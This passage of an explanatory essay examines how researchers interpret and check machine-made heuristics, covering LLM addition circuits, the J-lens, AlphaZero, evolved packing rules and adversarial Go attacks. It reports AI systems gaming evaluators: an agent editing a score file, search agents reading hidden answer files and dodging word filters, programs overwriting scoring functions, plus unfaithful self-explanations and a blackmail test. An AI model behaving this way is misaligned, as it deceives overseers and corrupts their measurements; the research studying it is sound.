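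The researchers also followed the heuristics through training, using saved copies of Pythia, and found that the final set built up gradually. At earlier stages, neurons already in their final roles accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution to accuracy. The researchers found no sign that the model had first used another method and then dropped it.

The study explains the models' successes better than their mistakes. On average, slightly more heuristic neurons matched the sums that the model got wrong than the ones it got right, so having too few applicable rules does not seem to explain the errors. The neurons supported the right answer somewhat less strongly in the sums that went wrong, but the difference was small. An engineer with a full list of the rules therefore could not easily predict which sums the model would get wrong, and so would only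 partly understand its method.

About four months later, in February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* described a more orderly method in three mid-sized models. It resembles adding angles on a clock face with the digits 0 to 9 spaced 36 degrees apart, where each number points to its last digit. To add 36 and 59, 36 points to 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 points to 9, at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, and the digit at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of the answer. The models represent numbers on a helix, which winds round while also moving forward, like the thread of a screw, so a position on it can record a number's size as well as its last digit. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) mentions earlier work by Nanda and colleagues, who had found that a small network trained on clock-style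 arithmetic also used rotation about a circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this "Clock" method in models including GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, so there are two accounts of how the same network adds. They may be compatible. A neuron that responds to one direction on the clock face would be active for every sum ending in 5, and Nikankin and colleagues' program would classify it as a heuristic. They had accepted an earlier finding of clock-like patterns in language models, but called it only a partial view. The difference still matters to someone who wants to rely on the model, because a collection of memorised rules could fail on any sum, whereas the clock method should work equally well at every point on the clock face. Both teams changed the model's activity and saw effects that fitted their account, so passing such tests does not rule out other accounts.

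### Asking the model how it works

A model's explanation of its own method can be wrong, although asking for one is much easier than tracing the computation. After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it to explain briefly how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced this longer exchange too and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method it described.

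The researchers attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to add because training rewards correct totals. It learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, most of which describe carrying, so its explanation need not match the method it uses.

It is also hard to tell that the model's explanation is wrong, because the arithmetic is correct and anyone who follows the steps will get 95. They will then expect the model to have trouble with carrying, and will see no reason to test 31 + 44, which involves no carrying. A wrong code comment can also mislead readers, but they can check it against the code. To check this explanation, the researchers needed a replacement model with 30 million features.

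Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Because everything a model writes can affect what it writes next, this reasoning can help produce the answer as well as explain it. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that written reasoning, too, often misrepresents what happens inside the model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what its newest model does.

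Researchers at Anthropic have since tried to find out which internal activity a model is able to put into words at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which appeared in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ it uses the average

*J*ℓ = E[∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ]

Here *h*ℓ is the activity at layer ℓ for one token, and *h*final is the activity at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in *h*ℓ would alter *h*final. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts, because a single prompt would mix up what the model could say in general with what it is saying in that prompt. From *J*ℓ they work out which words the present activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, which gives them a ranked list that anyone can read.

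The researchers checked the lists by swapping concepts inside the model. The model completes "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the list partway through, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. In other tests, they split the model's internal representation of a concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Yet when they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

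Some of what a model can report does guide its answers, but the same experiments show how much it leaves out. In one, the model read a Spanish passage while researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the readable part of its internal state. When questioned, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model had to predict the next word of a sentence that needed an adjective. It chose an adjective, but no word for that part of speech appeared in the lists until the researchers asked about it. The model was following a rule of grammar that it could not report at that moment.

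Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that after researchers remove the most active readable patterns, a model still writes fluently, answers multiple-choice questions and finds facts in a text, but its performance on problems with several steps drops almost to zero. The abilities that survive seem to rely on practised, automatic processing, which is where one would expect to find rules of thumb. Even where the lens works well, it tends to show results rather than rules. When the researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence, the lens's list showed "nine" and then "seven", but not how the model squared the number.

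The lens may be more useful for noticing that something is wrong. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the list. In a staged scenario that tempted another model to commit blackmail, the list contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model behaved well, but when the researchers suppressed those patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic calls the lens imperfect. Unless researchers extend it, it can name only concepts that fit in a single token. A suspicious word is a reason to investigate, but the absence of one does not prove that the model is behaving well. Anthropic has released the code, so outsiders can try the technique. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on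 an openly available model.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers already know the right answers in addition and grammar, and usually several ways to reach them. Recovering a method that people don't have is harder. The strongest attempt concerns AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already reported that many human chess concepts could be detected in the program's network, though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that were new to people and tried to teach them.

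AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play it preferred and some worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a vector *v*, a list of weights on the activations in one layer, that met the condition

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*

where *z*⁺(*t*) and *z*⁻(*t*) are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and of a worse one. This means that whatever *v* measures is at least as strong all the way along the preferred line. (For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the sign.) Many vectors can meet the condition, so they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which sets most of the weights to zero. When the same vector also separated good lines from bad ones in other positions, those positions became examples of the concept.

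The researchers tested whether the candidates were useful for teaching an early, weaker version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned the concept, and this eliminated 97.6 per cent of them. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently explain them better than patterns from human games did. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates remained.

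Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
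|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, inviting Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed, which justifies what looks like a wasted move. Several moves later, White can come out ahead by giving up the queen, a sacrifice that would lose the game if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of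 four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. They also concede that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general rather than teaching them the particular concepts. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped separate these effects. The statistics are also weaker than they look. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. The scoring also assumes that AlphaZero's move is the right one, which is usually but not always true, as flaws in superhuman Go programs have shown.

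It is also unclear what the grandmasters understood. They became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, and their comments suggest that they appreciated its plans. But the method produces no written description of a concept. Schut and colleagues wrote that the concept in the bishop puzzle seems to exploit an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but they acknowledged that this description might not capture it fully and that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. A player might learn such a concept from examples without being able to explain it to a student.

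### How far recovery can go

Optimists can point out that most of these results would have seemed far-fetched ten years ago. Researchers have found steps that nobody designed inside a commercial model, changed them, and obtained the answers they predicted. AlphaZero's network contains concepts that people recognise, which suggests that a machine's methods need not be entirely foreign. Recovery may even be complete in very small networks. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network to add six-digit numbers, worked out the algorithms it used, and copied it into a larger network. The larger network then learned subtraction and reused the copied parts for both tasks. If this worked for harder problems, engineers could build systems partly from components they already understood.

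Sceptics can cite the same papers. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture a small fraction of what happens in the model. They found the Dallas and addition mechanisms because their tools work well on such cases, and they call their examples a biased sample.

The published figures for how much of a model people can explain measure different things. The 96 per cent for arithmetic means that researchers found where the model does the calculation, on short sums that it already got right. Graphs were informative for a quarter of prompts. The J-lens accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in a model's activity, but that part of the activity can determine the answer. None of these figures measures how much of a model's behaviour someone could predict from an explanation,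 which is what an engineer would most like to know.

Another objection is that recovering heuristics takes too much labour. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and people still have to group its features and interpret them. A scheduler that places thousands of jobs a minute would produce far more cases than anyone could study. Developers may also retrain the network before the study is finished, as Wood and Rebera fear. Automation can do some of the work. Nikankin and colleagues had a program sort thousands of neurons, and once researchers have calculated the J-lens for a model, they can apply it to any text with little extra work. But a program can sort neurons only if someone has already defined the categories. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories came from patterns that people could recognise, and that the neurons left over showed no clear pattern.

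The leftover neurons raise the most serious doubt, that some methods may have no short description. Lindsey and colleagues found a possible example in a model's medical reasoning. Given the symptoms of a woman with dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy, the model activated features for the correct diagnosis and used them to suggest the next question, which is close to a textbook approach. In other cases it seemed to use many heuristics at once, some more medically sound than others. For a patient with symptoms of heart failure, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure and for a heart attack both made this question more likely, but only the heart failure features had clear causes in the patient's symptoms. An accurate description of that method might be a long list of influences of varying quality, and a shorter one would leave out the influences most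 likely to cause problems.

How much this matters depends on the question. An investigator needs to find only one mechanism to tell whether a model used Texas as a step or was inventing data. But predicting where a heuristic will fail requires knowing that no other important mechanism is at work, and no current tool can establish that in a large model. Novel methods are also harder to recognise. Researchers recognised the clock and the addition table because they knew some arithmetic, but nobody yet has a name for what AlphaZero was doing with the bishop.

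## How do heuristics fail when nobody knows why they work?

Engineers have learned most of what they know about how machine-made heuristics fail by seeing them fail. Some heuristics work on the cases used to score them and on little else. Others exploit a mistake in the evaluator, which is called reward hacking. A heuristic can also be excellent on average but have a flaw that rarely shows.

### Rules that fit only their training cases

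Designers of evolved bin-packing rules have usually tested them on cases much like those used in the search. Evolution of Heuristics, for example, used 30 sequences of items whose sizes all followed one Weibull distribution. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five evolved rules and five human-made ones on a much wider range of 6,064 sequences from 12 collections, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. It measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum, the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity.

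BestFit came first overall, and FunSearch's c12 came second. FunSearch's c14, the three-line formula that Herrmann and Pallez struggled to explain, came last.

| Bins used above the minimum | 5,000 items, sizes as in c14's training | All 12 collections |
|---|---|---|
| c14 | 0.69% | 113.21% |
| BestFit | 4.14% | 5.85% |

On average, c14 needed more than twice the minimum number of bins. One of the 12 collections also had item sizes that followed a Weibull distribution, with different parameters, and c14 was the worst rule even there.

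A small example shows how badly c14 can fail. Suppose each bin holds 1,000 and every item has size 100, so ten items fit in one bin. Before its last line, c14 gives a score of about −182 to a bin with 900 left and −101 to an empty bin. The last line then subtracts the previous bin's score, so an empty bin that follows a used one ends up with −101 + 182 = 81, while no used bin gets more than 0. As a result, c14 opens a new bin for every item and uses ten bins for ten items, while BestFit would use one.

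Anyone could have found this failure without understanding c14, by trying a few unusual sequences. Sim and colleagues found the general problem by testing on more data, about a year after FunSearch's results appeared. But with an explanation, people would have known which sequences to try. Herrmann and Pallez traced c12's advantage to the lack of items smaller than 20, so an engineer who knows this would test small items first. Their analysis probably also explains why c12 held up so well in the wider test. When bins hold thousands of units, nearly every gap is larger than 21, so c12 behaves much like FirstFit.

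Sim and colleagues also used a program to adjust the constants in the evolved rules. This improved c14's average result across the collections by less than 1 per cent and made c12's slightly worse. They suggest that no amount of tuning can fix rules this specialised. But this was not a strong test, because they tuned each rule on new cases from its original distribution. Tuning on the new workload might have helped more, as it did with Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule.

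A narrow rule can still be a good choice. A company whose jobs always resembled c14's training cases would use fewer bins with c14. The rule becomes a problem when the jobs change and nobody knows which features of the old jobs it depended on.

### A discarding rule that discarded nothing

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for every token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. With a long prompt, this store can take up more memory than the model's weights. Engineers therefore use heuristics that discard the stored numbers for tokens the model is unlikely to need. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such heuristics. Each candidate scored the tokens and was supposed to keep only the highest-scoring ones. The evaluator then tested how well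 a model with the reduced store could find information in a long text.

In one experiment, the researchers ran four searches of 500 attempts each. Two of the searches produced rules that scored 95.6 when set to discard 88 per cent of the tokens, compared with 95.7 for the model with nothing discarded. The best human-designed rules in the comparison scored about 70.

The researchers found this suspiciously good and looked at which tokens the two rules kept. They kept all of them. The original program had ended with this line, where *k* is the number of tokens to keep:

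```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

The function `argpartition` reorders the token positions so that the *k* highest-scoring ones come last, and `[-k:]` takes the last *k*. Suppose there are five tokens, numbered 0 to 4, and tokens 1 and 3 have the highest scores. With *k* = 2, the function might return 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, and `[-k:]` would reduce this to 1, 3. In both searches, the language model left out `[-k:]`, so the program returned every position. The evaluator measured the quality of the answers but never counted the tokens, so these programs looked like the best rules anyone had found.

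Poudel and colleagues restored the missing piece and retested the two rules, which scored 68.2 and 27.0. They also changed the evaluator to reject any program that keeps the wrong number of tokens.

A programmer who read the last line carefully could have found the fault without any theory of why some tokens matter more than others. But the researchers had a reason to look only because they understood the problem well enough to know that discarding 88 per cent of the tokens should lower the score. A program that appeared to keep 12 per cent but actually kept 30 might have scored high enough to win without raising suspicion.

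The same fault appeared in a longer search. By attempt 1,073, the search had found a legitimate rule that scored 90.7 while discarding 83 per cent of the tokens. By attempt 1,264, a program without `[-k:]` had replaced it as the best, with a score of 95.6, and the search did not keep the earlier rule. A comment in the file marked the code containing `[-k:]` as off limits, but the instructions to the language model did not mention the restriction, and the search software did not enforce it.

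### Evaluators that accept the wrong answer

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found similar gaps when they reused evaluators from earlier research to test AgentDiscover.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Score | Honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove noise from a signal | Two samples instead of the whole signal | 0.926 | 0.727 (the true signal) |
| Reorder a table's rows so that neighbours start alike | One invented row, repeated | 0.994 | 0.737 (best found) |
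| Spread a future workload evenly, using past workloads | A program that read the future workload from a file | 0.44 | 0.25 |

In the first two tasks, the evaluator did not check that the output answered the question. Some evaluators also ran the candidate program in the same process that calculated the score. The program could then replace the scoring function with its own or print a score of a billion, which the evaluator reported.

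Farahbakhsh and colleagues say their search agent found the exploits in the workload task. They had hidden the file from the agent, but the programs it submitted ran where they could read it. A filter for forbidden words didn't stop this, because a program can assemble a file's name from pieces. The agent also had programs print the workloads they were given. The evaluator returned the printed text as feedback, and later programs contained the answers. In the strongest run, this raised the best score from 0.153 to 0.201.

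The researchers closed these gaps by checking outputs against the original data, calculating scores in a separate process and withholding printed text. They left one flaw in place so that their results would remain comparable with earlier ones. The signal evaluator rewards smoothness so heavily that an overly smooth signal can score higher than the true one, even when the output has the right length. Anyone who uses this measure now has to remember that the highest-scoring method may not be the best.

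Understanding how a winning program works is of limited use here unless someone also knows what the task requires. A person who sees how a program repeats one row can still approve it if they don't know the rows were supposed to come from the original table.

Reports of this kind go back at least to Eurisko's self-crediting rule, and AlphaEvolve's users kept encountering new loopholes. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented. The accounts represent the work of more than 100 researchers, and most describe surprises that came up during other work rather than in tests staged to provoke misbehaviour. Dharna, Lu and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is commonplace. The collection supports the claim that it occurs in many fields, but cannot show how often, because the cases were chosen for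 being surprising.

Dharna and colleagues also note that language models can manipulate labelling systems to make their performance look better. This is a particular concern when the evaluator is also a language model, because it reads a program's comments as well as its code, and favourable comments might raise the program's score. An evaluator that only runs the program would ignore the comments.

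### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

Inspecting the output often exposes reward hacking. A flaw is harder to find in a method whose output is nearly always excellent. The best-documented example comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups.

David Wu's Go program KataGo, published in 2019, learned mainly by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. The attacker could also query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

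The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It induced KataGo to pass before KataGo's territory counted under the computer rules, and won 99.9 per cent of games against a version that did not search ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.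 For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

Amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go, but it beat KataGo because it had found a situation that KataGo misjudged. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

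As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had practised and analysed games with KataGo. Ordinary opponents had little reason to build the positions that exposed the flaws. People may also hesitate to call a superhuman program's strange move a mistake, because it is hard to tell a blunder from a discovery when you can't explain the move. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke with convention. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, the DeepMind researcher David Silver recalls that players thought the operator might have made an error. The move turned out to be brilliant, and players now accept the idea behind it.

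### Attempts to repair KataGo

The original win rates no longer apply, because Wu soon changed KataGo's training. From December 2022, a small share of its practice games began from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

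Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's defence, with another year of training. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different kind of network. They trained new attackers against all three.

| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
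|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row involves a different attacker, so the table does not show that KataGo got worse between 2023 and 2024. The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81 per cent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. But training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Another attacker used a trick that did not involve rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. It won 91 per cent of games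 against the network from December 2023 when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Networks trained since these tests may resist such attacks better.

Researchers still do not know why KataGo misjudges rings. Wu suggested that its network, a type that processes the board in small neighbourhoods, had learned a local way of judging whether a group of stones is safe, which fails when the group is large. If so, another kind of network might have avoided the problem. The third defence used one and still failed, which is evidence against Wu's suggestion. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is training a program against itself, since its opponent then has the same blind spots, but they have not tested this. Wang and colleagues had earlier compared the network's activity on two nearly identical positions, one with a ring and one without. The activity differed mainly in a few parts of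 one layer, which suggests where to look but does not explain the error.

The two repairs in 2022 show that a fault is easier to fix when people can explain it. The researchers knew exactly what was wrong with passing early, so they could write a rule that stopped that attack completely. People also understand the ring attack well enough to teach a novice how to avoid it. But nobody knows how the network judges a ring, so developers can't identify a faulty step to correct. They can only add examples and hope that the network learns the general lesson. In the nine-round defence, the network repeatedly learned to beat the latest attacker and then lost to a slightly different ring.

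If someone had explained how KataGo judges groups, people might have tested large rings years earlier. But the explanation would have had to cover this particular judgement, and nobody had a reason to single it out.

### Do human-made heuristics fail in the same ways?

Human-made heuristics also fail. In Sim and colleagues' comparison, the human-made rule NextFit, which keeps only one bin open at a time, finished ninth out of ten, just above c14. People also wrote all the faulty evaluators, so not all of these failures come from machine-made heuristics.

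Human-made rules for discarding stored context are unreliable too. Poudel and colleagues report that when 88 per cent of the tokens had to be discarded, a rule called ExpectedAttention scored 72.0 on one model, the best of the existing rules, but only 42.2 on another.

Automated search differs from hand design mainly in the number of candidates it tries. An engineer might try ten versions of a rule, while PolicySmith tried 500 in each search and FunSearch about a million. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed random errors. On average, the top scorer of ten will score about 1.5 standard deviations above its true quality, the top scorer of 500 about 3, and the top scorer of a million nearly 5. This is one reason rules found by a large search do worse on new cases than their scores suggested, although testing them on fresh data will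 reveal the exaggeration.

The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find a loophole in the evaluator. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting one. The chance that at least one of *n* independent candidates does so is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 0.1 per cent for ten candidates, about 5 per cent for 500 and practically 100 per cent for a million. Real candidates are not independent, since a search builds on whatever scored well before. This can make exploitation more likely, because a program that exploits a loophole slightly may lead to programs that exploit it fully.

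An automated search also relies more heavily on its evaluator. An engineer could easily leave out `[-k:]` by accident, but she knows the rule is supposed to save memory, so she would correct it if she noticed that it saved none, whatever its score. In Poudel and colleagues' search, the same mistake earned the top score and displaced a rule that worked as intended. Human researchers also chase benchmark scores, sometimes neglecting the real goal, so the difference is one of degree. But they usually have some idea of the goal apart from the score, while an automated search selects only for what the evaluator measures.

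With a human-made rule, there may also be a designer who can explain its assumptions. People did most of the design of Poudel and colleagues' own best rule, for example. They chose its three signals after reviewing earlier research, and the search only adjusted the weights slightly. The rule did very well at finding facts in a long text, but in an exploratory test with questions about whole books, it scored 10 per cent after discarding 88 per cent of the tokens, compared with 36 per cent for ExpectedAttention and 40 per cent with nothing discarded. Because the researchers knew what the signals measured, they could suggest that the rule failed because it favours tokens that matter to the most recent part of the text, while questions about long documents often depend on earlier parts. They needed a test to find the failure, but they then knew what sort of signal to add.

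Nobody can give a similar account of why c14 subtracts a neighbour's score. A language model could supply one if asked, but that account might be as unreliable as Claude's account of how it adds. Human designers can't always explain their choices either, because they change jobs, forget why they chose a number, or never had a good reason for it. They may also be unable to explain a failure in a part that training produced. Wu built KataGo, but he could only offer a hypothesis about the rings.

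Sim and colleagues' ranking also makes human designers look somewhat better than it should. All five of their human-made rules appear in a doctoral thesis from 1973, so people have had half a century to learn when to use each one. Most of the bad rules that people invented in that time never became standard comparisons. The evolved rules were about a year old when Sim and colleagues tested them, and came almost straight from the search. It would be fairer to compare them with rules that engineers had recently written for the same training cases, and to test both on other workloads.

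## Can checking a method replace understanding it?

Sim and colleagues ran c14 on more data and discovered how badly it could fail, without first explaining its formula. If checks always worked that well, people could safely use many methods that nobody understands. Engineers can test a method on unseen cases, search for its worst case, have a second AI inspect it, or prove that it has certain properties. Each check can miss failures that another would catch.

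### Tests on unseen cases

An engineer can test a new rule on cases that the search did not use, to see whether it fits only its training cases and to estimate an upper limit on how often it fails. If the rule fails on a share *p* of all cases, the chance that it passes all *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*. So if the rule passes 1,000 random cases, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of cases from the same source.

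An error rate of 0.3 per cent may be too high. At that rate, a scheduler that placed 5,000 jobs a minute would make 15 mistakes a minute. The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, and c14 shows how much can go wrong when they don't.

Random tests offer little protection against someone trying to cause a failure. Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* describes how MIT students changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with full confidence. A random photograph would almost never contain such a pixel pattern, so testing the classifier on another million photographs would probably not have exposed the weakness.

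### Searches for the worst case

A worst-case search deliberately looks for failures. When a problem is very small, a program can try every possible input. With five items whose sizes are whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are 100,000 possible sequences, and a laptop could run a rule on all of them. But the result would hold only for five items. With 20 items there are 10²⁰ sequences, so the search has to be selective.

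In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) built such a search into a design tool called Robusta. They started from a rule that Microsoft uses to route traffic through its network. The rule sends each small demand along its shortest path, then finds the best routes for the rest. An existing program, MetaOpt, takes mathematical descriptions of a rule and of the best possible routing, and looks for traffic on which the two differ most. The rule did badly, for example, when a few large demands shared links with many small ones, because it placed the small demands first and left too little room for the large ones.

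Robusta groups such cases by the kind of traffic. A language model receives the cases with an explanation of what went wrong and suggests improvements. A search like FunSearch's then produces a separate rule for each group. For the group with a few large demands, the new rule placed the largest demands first.

Karimi and colleagues tested the results on a network of 20 nodes, using 1,500 difficult cases that the model had not seen. For each case they measured the gap between a rule's performance and the best possible. The worst gap for Robusta's rules was 0.5 per cent of the original rule's worst gap, compared with 14 per cent for FunSearch's rules. The claim that Robusta's worst-case performance is 28 times better comes from this comparison.

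However, the figure measures how the new rules perform on bad cases for Microsoft's rule, not on their own worst cases. MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of the rule it analyses, and the language models could not provide one for the rules they wrote, so Karimi and colleagues looked for bad cases only for Microsoft's rule. The new rules may have different weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Even on the known weaknesses, the improvement was smaller on a network of 196 nodes, where a rule designed on a smaller network cut the worst gap from 46 to 27 per cent.

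Any failure a search finds is real, but finding none shows only that this search, with this much effort, did not succeed. A later search may still find one, as the repeated attacks on KataGo did.

Karimi and colleagues also found that explanations made the search more useful. In a comparison of single steps, the language model improved the rule most when it worked from suggestions based on bad cases and the reasons for them, rather than from the bad cases alone. They argue that human designers of network rules have made progress the same way, by working out why the previous rule fell short.

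### A second AI as inspector

More testing doesn't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a second AI agent reads each program after the evaluator has scored it and decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The search stops building on programs that the agent flags.

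They tested it on the problem of placing 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the radii add up to as much as possible. Each search had a budget of 40 million tokens. The table shows the average number of programs per search across two searches, and the best valid score from either.

| Model that wrote the programs | Inspector | Programs | Flagged | Best valid score |
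|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

When the stronger model could also consult a record of earlier attempts, the inspector flagged 16.6 per cent of its programs. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, though two models and one problem are not much evidence for a general trend.

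Without the inspector, searches with the stronger model reported scores above 10 billion. The researchers removed these false scores afterwards by discarding everything above 3. Anyone who understands the problem can justify a filter like this. If the radii of 26 circles add up to *S*, their areas add up to at least π*S*²/26. This is more than the area of the square when *S* is above 2.88, so any higher score must be false, whatever the program does. With the stronger model, the filter gave the same best score as the inspector and needed almost no extra computation. With the weaker model, the inspector made the result slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the tokens it used.

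A filter like this can't catch a program that exploits a flaw to get a believable score. The inspector might, but nobody measured how many exploits it missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected. The inspector was also the weaker of the two models, even when judging the stronger one's programs. Researchers could test the inspector by mixing known exploits with legitimate programs and counting how many of the exploits it catches.

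### What a formal proof covers

A proof can cover every possible case, including those nobody would think to test, but it establishes only the property that someone stated. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a packing rule never overfills a bin. If the rule opens a new bin for every item, the proof is easy, because no item is larger than a bin. But if each bin holds 10 and ten items of size 1 arrive, the rule uses ten bins when one would be enough.

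c14 has the same property, because the packing program lets it choose only among bins with enough room. This did not prevent it from opening a new bin for every item in the example with bins of 1,000 and items of 100.

The engineer could ask for more, such as a proof that a rule never uses more than twice the fewest possible bins. FirstFit has such a proof. Suppose it finished with two bins each no more than half full. The first item in the later bin would have fitted in the earlier one when it arrived, so FirstFit would not have opened the later bin for it. So at most one bin can be half full or less. If FirstFit uses *k* bins of capacity *C*, the items add up to more than (*k* − 1)*C*/2. Any packing therefore needs more than (*k* − 1)/2 bins, so *k* is at most twice the minimum.

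This proof rules out the wasteful rule above and helps a reader see why FirstFit is not too wasteful. But a rule could still waste half of a company's machines without breaking the guarantee. And if users overstate how much memory their jobs need, a proof about the stated sizes does not show that the scheduler uses real memory well.

Before a computer can check a proof, a person or an AI has to write the statement and every step in a formal language such as Lean. The program then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. Nobody has to follow the argument, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, and that the proof does not rely on an extra assumption added as an axiom.

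### 722 manuscripts in one day

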